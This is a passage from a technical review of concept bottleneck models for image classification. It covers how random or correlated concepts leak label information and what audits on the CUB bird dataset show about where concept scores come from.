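Many recent models have far more concepts because they don't need people to annotate images. They use vision-language models such as CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that matching images and text have similar embeddings. A language model writes phrases such as "pointed ears", and each phrase's concept score is the similarity between its embedding and the image's. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck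 Models*, compared nine recent models on eleven datasets and found that their average number of concepts ranged from 291 to 8,192.

The image network usually stays frozen, and the label predictor is usually a single linear layer. Let z be the image's embedding, a list of d numbers. If each of k concepts has an embedding of the same length, stacking these as the rows of a matrix W₁ gives the concept scores s = W₁z, up to a scaling of z. A linear label predictor with weights W₂ and offsets b then computes

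W₂s + b = W₂(W₁z) + b = (W₂W₁)z + b.

The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the whole model is one linear classifier applied to the image embedding. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem. It also affects models that learn W₁ from data, unless they apply a nonlinear function between the embedding and the label.

How much the bottleneck filters out depends on the number of concepts. If an embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two concepts have the scores s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂, the label predictor can recover z₁ as (s₁ + s₂)/2 and z₂ as (s₁ − s₂)/2, whatever the concepts are called. In general, if the embedding z has d numbers and d of the concept embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix V recovers z from the concept scores W₁z, so that VW₁z = z. The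 label predictor can then copy any linear classifier W on the embedding by using the weights W₂ = WV.

With fewer than d independent concepts, some directions in the embedding have no effect on any score, so the label predictor cannot recover them. The choice of concepts then determines which part of the embedding reaches the label predictor. Tapli and colleagues state that the collapse makes the model's behavior independent of the concept set, but this is strictly true only with at least d independent concepts.

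Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much gets through when the concepts are random. They filled W₁ with random numbers from a normal distribution and asked how closely the best linear label predictor could copy a classifier that computes wᵀz + b from the embedding. They proved that the expected squared error E(k) satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k < d, and E(k) = 0 when k ≥ d.

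Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most. The bound shrinks steadily because k random directions capture, on average, a fraction k/d of ‖w‖². For an embedding of 512 numbers, 256 random concepts halve the bound compared with no concepts, and 512 are enough to reproduce every output exactly. High label accuracy can take fewer concepts, since a classifier only has to rank the correct label first.

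### Random words in place of concepts

Tapli and colleagues tested two concept lists unrelated to the images in ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. One list contained random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and the other contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. With two linear layers, both lists gave more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings. The first list had 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 numbers in a standard embedding from ResNet-50, the image network they used.

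They then made the extractor nonlinear by inserting a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers. With random strings, the nonlinear model was about 25 points less accurate than with relevant concepts, but it still classified more than half of the images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. The ReLU stops the matrices from merging but doesn't make the scores faithful. The extractors in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiments also contained ReLUs, and they leaked. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the label predictor to imitate the classifier without concepts, but they caution that the resulting models need further checks for leakage.

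*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) reports a broader comparison, using random phrases of one to five words from an English word list as concepts and CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, an ordinary bottleneck model reached 63.5% accuracy with 8 random phrases, 89.8% with 64, and 92.6% with 512. A linear classifier on the embeddings reached 94.6%. The theorem allows a model with 512 independent concepts to copy that classifier perfectly, so the remaining gap probably comes from training. The random phrases may have similar embeddings, in which case copying the classifier requires very large weights.

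### Splitting the bottleneck into a tree

Wang and Paschke propose a concept flow model, which replaces the single bottleneck with a decision tree. On CIFAR-10, the first split separates animals from vehicles, and later splits separate smaller groups. Each split has its own short list of concepts, and the probability of a label is essentially the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

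The proposition on random concepts assumes that a linear classifier could separate the categories perfectly using the full embeddings. An ordinary bottleneck with on the order of d random concepts preserves this separation with high probability. A tree with m branching points needs a separate set of about that size at each point, so the total is on the order of m × d.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit the factor of m. With four branching points and 64 random phrases at each, the tree reached 88.9% accuracy, close to the 89.7% that an ordinary bottleneck reached with 64 phrases in all. In both cases, high accuracy took far fewer than d random concepts. The tree therefore delays the leak but does not prevent it, and with 512 phrases in total it reached 90.4%.

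The next table compares random phrases with meaningful concepts written by a language model. All models in a row have the same total number of concepts, except the linear classifier on the embeddings in the last column. UCF-101 contains frames from videos of human actions, and the other datasets, except CUB, show everyday objects and animals.

| Dataset | Concepts | Single bottleneck, random | Single bottleneck, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful | No concepts |
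|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

ImageNet is the only dataset with more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, and there the single bottleneck does equally well with random and meaningful concepts, as expected from the algebra. On CUB, it does 13 points better with meaningful concepts than with random ones. Telling similar birds apart depends on small differences, and 400 random phrases evidently miss many of the directions in the embedding that capture those differences.

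The tree gains more from meaningful concepts than the single bottleneck does, mainly because random phrases do worse in the tree. Much of this difference arises because each branching point has few concepts. On CIFAR-10, each of the four points has about 15 phrases, and a single bottleneck with only 16 random phrases also drops to 72.0% accuracy. The tree also has an advantage when concepts are scarce. With about five meaningful concepts in use per category, it reached 90.7%, compared with 85.9% for a single bottleneck that took its concepts from an existing database.

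A concept can beat random phrases and still be unfaithful. For a picture of a cat, the single bottleneck used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". The tree avoided those concepts but made other mistakes. For example, it correctly classified a picture of the weightlifting move "clean and jerk", but "child-sized cleaning tool" was among the top concepts on the path. Wang and Paschke suspect that the word "clean" in the category name caused this.

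### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Since random concepts work better in larger numbers, Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models by their number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts a model uses to predict each label. A penalty during training sets most of the label predictor's weights to zero, and researchers adjust its strength until the model reaches the desired NEC. Srivastava and colleagues report that, at an NEC of 5, their model beat earlier ones by 4.27% to 51.09% on five benchmarks. That model gets its concept annotations from an object detector, which has to locate each concept in the picture. Its concept layer and label predictor are both linear, so the theorem on random concepts applies to it too, and the limit on NEC helps reduce leakage.

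Wang and Paschke's experiments give this approach some support. They trained a single bottleneck with 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 84.5% under the weakest penalty to 38.8% under the strongest. A model with meaningful concepts kept 84.4% accuracy with only three effective concepts per category. The comparison is loose because they did not match the number of effective concepts in the two models.

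Zhao and colleagues object that NEC requires changes to training and careful tuning. They propose a score that works on any finished model, which divides label accuracy by (logₖ m)^0.25, where m is the number of concepts and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish all the categories. The penalty for adding concepts is mild. With 1,000 categories, k is 10, and going from 100 to 1,000 concepts lowers the score by only about 10% if accuracy stays the same. But the same increase could let a bottleneck that had filtered out most of a 512-number embedding pass all of it, and the resulting gain in accuracy could easily outweigh the penalty.

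Both measures count concepts without accounting for what each score contains. Even a single score can leak heavily, as in the one-concept x-ray models of Margeloiu and colleagues.

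## How concepts become entangled with one another or take on the wrong meaning

Concept scores can leak information about one another as well as about the label, often because the concepts are correlated in the training data. Suppose half the birds in a dataset have black wings, half have black tails, and the two annotations agree for 95% of the photographs. Suppose also that no photograph shows the tail.

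An extractor that did not use the wings could do no better than score "black tail" at 0.5 every time, for a concept loss of 0.693 nats. If it detects wing color correctly, it can score "black tail" at 0.95 for black-winged birds and 0.05 for the rest. That cuts the loss to 0.199 nats and gives 95% concept accuracy, but the tail score is wrong in every photograph where only the wings or only the tail is black. The 0.95 correctly estimates how often black-winged birds in this dataset have black tails, but it is based entirely on the wings.

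Copying also makes the scores share more information than the true concept values do. The true values share about 0.71 bits, because knowing the wing color still leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the tail. The scores share a full bit because the wing score determines the tail score, and the extra 0.29 bits are interconcept leakage.

### Why copying lowers both losses

Copying directly lowers the concept loss, as the example shows, and it can also lower the label loss. If the label depends on tail color, a label predictor trained on true concepts relies on the tail score, and a tail score copied from the wing score gives it the right color 95% of the time instead of half the time. A jointly trained predictor could take the same information from the wing score itself, so copying helps it only if the wing score is sometimes wrong.

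Parisini and colleagues suggest that interconcept leakage helps correct errors, because the label predictor can still reach the right label when some concept predictions are poor. If three concept scores all encode the same fact and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote among them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Errors on one photograph are rarely independent, though, since poor lighting can spoil all three scores at once. The redundancy can also mislead a reader into taking three agreeing scores for three separate observations.

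Copying is easy because an extractor usually computes all its scores from the same internal features. Once training produces a feature for black wings, the tail score can use it through a single large weight. Even if the photographs did show the tail, learning to recognize it would lower the loss by at most 0.199 nats more than copying does, and copying would be wrong only on the 5% of photographs where wings and tail differ.

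### Experiments with correlated concepts

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested this on computer-generated pictures of two to four shapes. The concepts were whether a picture contained a cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus or icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). The researchers controlled how often two of the shapes appeared together and tested the extractor on pictures without that correlation. They didn't train a label predictor, so any entanglement came from the concept annotations alone.

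As the correlation between torus and icosphere increased, the extractor kept recognizing the torus, but its accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. For balanced concepts, this means that the two labels agree in about 95% of pictures, as in the wing and tail example. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations. The drop did not appear on a test set with the same correlation as the training set.

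They then trained models on datasets in which two shapes appeared either together or not at all. The table gives concept accuracy for four of the fifteen pairs, measured on pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

| Correlated pair | Cube | Sphere | Cylinder | Cone | Torus | Icosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 99.5% | 77.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Torus and icosphere | 99.3% | 82.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
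| Cylinder and cone | 74.2% | 99.7% | 44.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% |

In the first three rows, the extractor learned the more distinctive shape and apparently used its score for the other shape too. This would explain why the lowest accuracies are near 44% rather than 50%. A copied score is correct only when both shapes are present or both are absent, which happens in about 44% of pictures if those with two, three and four different shapes are equally common. In the last row, the extractor learned each shape only partly.

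The failure also lowered accuracy on shapes outside the pair. When the extractor failed to learn the cube, its accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77.2%, probably because the two shapes normally share features. Training a separate network for each concept restored accuracy on the cylinder to about 98% but left the cube at 44%, because separate networks don't add the missing evidence about which shape an annotation refers to.

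When some pictures show only one of the two shapes, giving those pictures more weight in the loss helps. At a correlation of 0.88, about 6% of the pictures show only one shape, and a weight of 12 raises their share of the total weight to roughly 43%. This improved accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0%. At a correlation of 0.94, the best weight improved it from 71.9% to 80.6%. Heidemann and colleagues tested this with only one correlated pair at a time, but real datasets have many.

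One study using the CUB bird dataset compared each concept's accuracy on photographs where it and another concept were both present or both absent with its accuracy on photographs where only one was present. Accuracy was lower in the second group for strongly correlated pairs, but higher for pairs that rarely occur together, such as small and medium body size. Both results would follow if the model inferred one concept from the other, but birds that break a common pattern may also be harder to recognize for other reasons.

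### Correlation can raise accuracy

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, used colored handwritten digits to study concept embedding models. They gave each digit a matching color and varied how often digit and color matched, from 0% to 100% of images. Concept accuracy, label accuracy and accuracy after interventions all rose as matches became more common. When a color nearly always appears with a 7, a model can also use the color to recognize a 7. The design suggests that digit and color matched as often in the test images as in the training images. If so, these gains don't show how well the models would recognize a 7 in the wrong color.

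The researchers also checked whether the models represented related concepts by similar vectors. Even when digit and color always matched, the vector closest to a concept's own belonged to the wrong concept in 13% of cases. On CUB, they trained the same kind of model several times and compared each concept's three nearest neighbors across runs. The neighbors overlapped by 3%, about what would be expected by chance with 112 concepts. Distance is an imperfect test because the training loss doesn't require related concepts to have similar vectors, but these results still mean that a person cannot use the vectors to find out which concepts depend on one another.

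Correlations between concepts are also useful outside the extractor. Raman and colleagues recorded how often concepts occurred together in the annotations, then used these records to fill in concepts that a person had not corrected. On CUB, this raised label accuracy when the person had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. Using the model's own concept vectors instead lowered accuracy by up to 10%. With the annotation records, inferring the tail from the wings is a separate step that a person can inspect.

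Raising the weight on the concept loss usually reduces leakage in ordinary bottleneck models, but when Parisini and colleagues raised it in concept embedding models, each concept's vector became more informative about the other concepts. The concept loss applies only to a probability that the model computes from the vectors, so the vectors can hold other information. The measure they used for vectors does not subtract the information that the true concepts share, so on datasets with correlated concepts, part of the increase may reflect better learning of each vector's own concept.

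### Familiar parts in unseen combinations

A copied score does the most harm when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) tested this on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in 50 classes. Each class has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, and each part comes in three to nine variants. The researchers withheld ten classes from training but kept every variant of each part in the other forty.

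The label predictor was a fixed table listing the parts of all 50 classes. It assigned a class only when the predicted parts matched exactly one class. A network that predicted all five parts from the whole picture was 94% to 99% accurate on each part for familiar classes. On the withheld classes, its accuracy was 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. The table assigned a class to 46% of the birds from withheld classes, and 93% of those assignments were wrong.

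One class withheld from training differed from a training class only in its wings. For a picture of this bird, the model predicted the wings that usually appeared with the bird's beak in training, and the table returned the training class. All five predicted parts were consistent with a real class, so the error couldn't be detected from the explanation.

To measure copying, Ngo and colleagues selected birds in which one part did not have its usual companion, then grayed out the part that might be misleading the model. This lowered the rate of reporting the usual companion by 5.5 percentage points for the whole-picture network and 4.8 points for a concept embedding model. It had almost no effect on networks that saw only a crop of each part. Because the test grays out one part at a time, it could miss a reading that the model infers from several other parts together.

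The annotations contributed to the problem. About 41% of the training pictures are missing at least one part that the class-level labels still list. This rewards the models for guessing at parts they cannot see, as the per-species labels in CUB do. The researchers retrained the models only on visible parts and ignored the models' predictions for any part that a separate network could not locate. The table shows how often the models were wrong when they named a withheld class.

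| How the model reads the parts | Trained on all listed parts | Trained on visible parts |
|---|---|---|
| One network, whole picture | 93.3% | 60.1% |
| Concept embedding model, whole picture | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| One network per part, whole picture | 33.0% | 5.6% |
| One network per part, crop of that part | not tested | 0.5% |

Sharing a network made a large difference when the input was the whole picture, but hardly any when the input was crops. A single network given the crops of all five parts was wrong only 0.9% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.8% with crops three times the size of the part, which contained 2.7 other parts on average. Copying from a visible neighbor therefore explains only some of the errors, and the researchers have not established why training on whole pictures causes the rest.

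The evidence of copying was clearer in photographs of real traffic signs. When the whole-picture model misread the pictogram on an unseen type of sign, 84% of its wrong answers were pictograms that occur with the same frame in training, compared with 18% expected from how common each pictogram is. Reading each part from its own crop reduced this share to 32%, but the model was still wrong on 67% of the signs it named. Most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms, especially rare ones.

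### Why removing correlation is not enough

One possible remedy is to make the concept representations uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between the directions in a network's internal representation and rotates them so that each named concept lines up with one direction. The model had to predict whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. They aligned two directions with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left others free to capture "is a 3".

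The result passed the method's purity checks, but the researchers could still predict each of the three concepts from any of the directions. The label predictor also gave the concepts different importance than the true rule does. Even faithful scores would allow some of this prediction, because a digit that is a 1 cannot be a 2. Mahinpei and colleagues give two further reasons for it. First, the purity checks reduce each concept's representation to a single number, while the label predictor receives the full representation, which can hold more information. Second, two uncorrelated quantities can still share information.

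In a small invented example, two independent concepts are each present half the time, and a positive score means that a concept is present.

| Black wings | Striped breast | Wing score | Breast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | −1 | −1 |
| absent | present | −2 | +1 |
| present | absent | +1 | −1 |
| present | present | +2 | +1 |

Both scores always have the right sign. Their correlation is zero, because the products of the two scores are 1, −2, −1 and 2, which add up to zero. Yet you can tell from the size of the wing score whether the breast is striped, so the two scores share a full bit of information. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, and here the wing score is farther from zero when the breast is striped, whether the score is positive or negative.

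Decorrelation can also remove correlations that really exist between concepts. In the opening example, black wings and black tails have a correlation of 0.9, so faithful scores for them must also be correlated. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated would make at least one of them less accurate.

When concepts are independent, Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimizing the mutual information between their scores, which would rule out the code in the table. They warn that each score could still mix several concepts. Suppose the wing score is correct, but the breast score is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present and 0 otherwise. The two scores are independent, since the wing color doesn't help predict the breast score. But the breast score is wrong whenever the wings are black, which is half the time. Comparing the breast score with annotations of the breast would reveal this error,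 which a test for independence would miss.

### When a correct label leaves the concepts undetermined

A concept bottleneck model can predict every label correctly even when its concepts are wrong. Consider a stairwell light with a switch at each end. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. A model scores "upstairs switch up" and "downstairs switch up" from photographs of both switches, then applies this fixed rule to predict whether the light is on. If its extractor inverts both scores, the model still predicts every label correctly. Training on the state of the light alone cannot reveal the error. Annotating the upstairs switch as well can, because if that score and the label are both right, the downstairs score must be right too.

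Concepts can take on unintended meanings but still satisfy the known rule and give the correct label. Ngo and colleagues, citing Marconato and colleagues, call these cases reasoning shortcuts. Let c be the true concept values, β the fixed rule that turns concepts into a label, and α(c) the values that the extractor outputs. The model predicts every training label correctly when β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data. The concepts are identified, meaning that the data determine what they stand for, when the only α that satisfies this condition and matches the available concept annotations is α(c) = c.

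In the stairwell, each combination of switch positions produces the same light as its inverse, so for each of the four combinations the extractor can report either the correct one or its inverse. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible mappings, only one of them correct. Annotating the upstairs switch in photographs of one combination reduces the number to 8, and annotating it for all four combinations leaves only the correct mapping. A few annotations of a single concept may therefore not be enough if they cover only some of the combinations.

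The number of annotations needed depends on the extractor's design. If the extractor reads each switch from a separate crop, the upstairs score can depend only on the upstairs switch. Then only two mappings preserve every label, one where both scores are right and one where both are inverted. One annotated photograph is enough to decide between them.

If each class has its own distinct list of concept values, as in FunnyBirds, a correct class label determines every concept. But this holds only for the combinations in the training data. The whole-picture model had annotations for all its concepts and predicted them almost perfectly for familiar birds, but on unseen combinations it still reported the parts of the wrong class.

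A concept bottleneck model usually learns its label predictor too, which gives it more freedom in what its concept scores represent. Suppose the stairwell model has correct annotations for the upstairs switch and none for the downstairs switch, and can learn any rule for the light. Its second score can then represent the position of the downstairs switch, whether the light is on, or the inverse of either, because in each case some rule turns the two scores into the correct label. If the second score represents whether the light is on, the label predictor can ignore the upstairs switch, and the unit named "downstairs switch up" predicts the label instead of the switch's position.

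Annotating every concept in every training image rules out these mappings for rounded scores, provided the concept loss has enough weight, but the decimals can still leak information. Annotations don't constrain units that lack them. In some training runs of the majority experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the free unit also held information about the two concepts that already had their own scores.

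## Where the accuracy comes from on the standard bird dataset

Saralajew and colleagues audited two models on CUB to find out how much of their label accuracy comes from the concepts. The two were a jointly trained bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which predicts the label from a vector for each concept but shows people only a score for each. They trained each model twice, once on the per-species concept labels that most papers use and once on the crowdworkers' answers for each photograph.

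### Labels that reward recognizing the species

The two kinds of label agree 82% of the time, so a worker's answers for one photograph differ from the species list on about 20 of the 112 concepts. In almost two thirds of these disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the list marks as absent.

A model that recognizes the species can ignore these differences and output the species list. The joint model matched the species lists on 94.8% of concepts, which is about 6 errors per photograph. A crowdworker's answers would have produced about 20. The model matched the per-image answers 81% of the time, about as often as the lists did. If it detected the attributes that set one photograph apart from others of its species, it should have matched those answers more often than the lists did.

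Training on per-image answers did not fully remove this tendency. A joint model trained that way matched the per-image answers 80% of the time but matched the species lists, which it was not trained on, 84% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that both sets of labels describe the same attributes. The same result would also occur if the model predicted what is typical of the species, which is often the best available guess when one worker's answer is noisy. The model's concept scores had an AUC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing.

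The researchers' best classifier trained on per-image annotations, a neural network, reached 37.5% species accuracy, which they use as a reference for what the concepts alone contribute. Linear classifiers and decision trees did only slightly worse, so a more powerful classifier would probably not help much, but better annotations might. An extractor trained on thousands of photographs can average out individual annotators' errors, so faithful concept scores could support accuracy above 37.5%, though nobody knows how far above.

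### Recovering the species from the scores

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a finished model's outputs to find out what information they contain. Saralajew and colleagues trained probes to predict the species from the soft concept scores, from the rounded scores and, for the concept embedding model, from its concept vectors. They compared the probes' accuracy with the model's own label accuracy. Random guessing would give 0.5% accuracy.

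| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Concept embedding | per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint bottleneck | per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Concept embedding | per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

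The bypass gap, as the researchers call it, is the difference between a model's own accuracy and the probe's accuracy on soft scores. For the concept embedding model, it is 7.2 points with per-species labels and 15.3 with per-image labels. The probe on the vectors closes most or all of the gap, so the vectors contain species information that the displayed scores lack. The probe's accuracy on the vectors also makes it unlikely that the probes are too weak to find what the scores contain.

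The joint model has a bypass gap of 3.6 points with per-species labels and 1.0 with per-image labels. An ordinary bottleneck model computes its label from the concept scores alone, so the gap more likely arises because the model's label predictor was trained together with the extractor, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores. Saralajew and colleagues raise this explanation, but they also interpret the gap as some remaining dependence on information outside the concepts.

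With per-species labels, rounding the concept scores lowers accuracy by less than one point in either model. Most of the species information is therefore in which concepts the model marks as present. The researchers checked this for the concept embedding model by assigning each photograph to the species whose list best matched the rounded scores. This method was 70.5% accurate, and the best-matching list differed from the rounded scores on an average of 3.9 of the 112 concepts.

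The decimals matter more with per-image labels, where rounding the concept scores lowers the accuracy they support by 5.1 points for the joint model and 13.5 for the concept embedding model. The joint model's rounded scores still support 52% accuracy, well above the 37.5% from the annotations. Some of that gap may come from averaging out the workers' errors, and some from species cues. The concept embedding model's rounded scores support only 38.8%, close to the figure for the annotations, although the model itself is right 67.5% of the time. A person who read only its yes-or-no concepts would miss much of the information behind its predictions.

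### Limiting each score to a small patch

To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a model whose parts they could swap. An image network computes features at many positions in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. At each position, the model turns the features into a vector for each concept and measures how closely that vector's direction matches that of a vector learned for the concept. The concept's score is the highest similarity at any position. A linear probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores, so it can use only the information they contain.

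The researchers varied three things:

- The receptive field, which is the part of the photograph that can affect the features at one position. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, it covers most or all of the picture. In the BagNet networks, it is a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. The largest of these covers about 2% of the picture.
- The heads, which are the layers that turn image features into concept vectors. Either each concept has its own head or all concepts share one.
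- The training, which used either the concept loss alone or the concept and label losses jointly.

All models in the table trained on per-species labels.

| Image network | Heads | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
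| BagNet, 9 pixels | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | separate | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The ResNet-50 in the first row was trained only on concepts, yet species can be predicted from its concept scores with 72% accuracy, almost the same as the joint model's accuracy in the probe experiment. When every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, the concept loss alone rewards a model for recognizing the species.

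Shrinking the receptive field from the whole picture to a 33-pixel patch lowered the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%, and smaller patches lowered it to 32% and 16%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from beyond a local patch. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the first drop, since the probe kept more than half of its accuracy with the 33-pixel patch.

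Replacing ResNet-50 with a BagNet lowered concept accuracy as well as shrinking the receptive field, partly because a small patch cannot show the shape of a wing or a pattern that spans the breast. With per-species labels, worse concept predictions reveal less about the species, so species accuracy would drop somewhat even if the model used the right evidence throughout. But concept accuracy cannot explain the whole drop. The ResNet-50 with a shared head and the BagNet with 17-pixel patches have similar concept accuracy, at 82.5% and 84.0%, but predicting species from their concept scores gives 64.7% and 32.0% accuracy. These two models also differ in their heads, but the gap is large.

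Joint training raised the probe's accuracy on the 33-pixel BagNet from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The label loss evidently made the scores better at separating species and worse at representing the concepts. In the original bird models of Koh and colleagues, concept accuracy was slightly higher with joint training. An extractor that uses the whole image may be able to reduce both losses, while one limited to small patches has to trade one off against the other. The weight on the concept loss would also matter. The researchers did not train a joint ResNet-50 version of this model, so the audit does not show how much of the joint model's original advantage came from better image features.

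Giving all concepts one shared head lowered both kinds of accuracy, especially with small patches. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the way the model scores concepts. If a patch shows a brown, striped wing, a single vector has to point toward both "brown wing" and "striped wing", which is possible only if the vectors for those two concepts are close together. Separate heads avoid this conflict. Because the explanation depends on how this model scores concepts, the comparison provides little evidence about whether shared heads cause leakage in ordinary models.

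An ordinary model also lets the length of a vector affect the scores. It multiplies the image's feature vector g by a weight vector w for each concept, which gives

w · g = ‖w‖‖g‖ cos θ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖g‖ are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. A longer g raises every positive score at once, without pointing more closely toward any concept. In a separate experiment on an ordinary bottleneck model, fixing both lengths at 1 cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell by only about one point. The researchers infer that length carries species information. Their patch model ignores length too, however, and its ResNet-50 version with a shared head still supports 64.7%, so species information can get into the scores without it.

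The most restricted model combines 33-pixel patches, separate heads, length-free scores and training on concepts alone. Its scores give 43% species accuracy with per-species labels and 25% with per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues describe both as close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. Only the 25% is directly comparable, because the 37.5% comes from per-image annotations. The gap between them suggests that the restricted model also loses some legitimate information.

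The researchers tested only some combinations of these choices. For example, they tested joint training only with 33-pixel patches and separate heads. They therefore present the results as evidence of how species information gets in, not as an exact breakdown of a standard model's accuracy.

### The head stands in for other parts

A score based on a small patch can still come from the wrong patch. With a BagNet, anyone can trace each score to the exact patch that produced it, and CUB marks the location of each of 15 body parts with a single point. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the patch for a concept lay within about 34 pixels of the matching body part. They included a concept only if the model correctly predicted it as present, the worker was reasonably sure of it and the part was visible.

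| Body region | Trained on per-species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With per-species labels, the model usually predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the bird's head. The head often identifies the species, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so the head helps predict every concept. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because the head looks the same whether or not the annotator saw a striped wing.

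The measure somewhat favors the head. The head's marked points lie close together, while a patch at the edge of the belly can show belly feathers and still be more than 34 pixels from the belly's single point. Comparing body regions is therefore risky, but the bias affects both kinds of training labels alike. In a stricter test, the researchers took concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as two parts of the same color, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other. It was closer 51.9% of the time with per-species labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%.

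### Blurring the named part

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts. Both models in the table were trained on per-species labels. They use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Range of scores | Fall, named part blurred | Fall, random area blurred | Fall, unrelated part blurred |
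|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch model (33 pixels) | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
| Concept embedding model | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

Blurring the part that a concept names lowers the patch model's score for that concept, but blurring an unrelated part also lowers it substantially. Much of the response to the named part comes from head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.755 when the researchers blurred the head. Scores for the other concepts fell by only 0.135 when the researchers blurred the parts they name. These results agree with the location test.

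In the concept embedding model, blurring the part a concept names changed the concept's displayed probability almost no more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the blur removed information that mattered to the prediction. A small fall in a probability near 1 can mean a large fall in the logit. For example, a fall from 0.999 to 0.965 cuts the logit from 6.9 to 3.3. But a person sees the probabilities, and comparing them before and after the blur would give little idea why the species had changed.

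### Earlier maps and masking tests

As early as 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues questioned where bird concepts come from, based on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. Both the joint and independent models had this problem, so the label loss could not be the only cause. However, the researchers showed only a few examples and suspected that saliency methods might be poorly suited to these models.

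Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured how far the most relevant pixel for a concept was from the bird part the concept names. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backward through the network and divides it among the pixels. Relevance generally spread over the whole bird, often with a strong response at the eyes, and concepts with similar scores had similar maps. For an independently trained model, the distance averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Integrated gradients, one of the methods Margeloiu and colleagues had used, put the pixel about a third farther away in the same model, so the measured distance depends on the method. The researchers attributed the mismatch to labeling concepts by species, which gives male and female mallards the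 same list of concepts even though they look very different.

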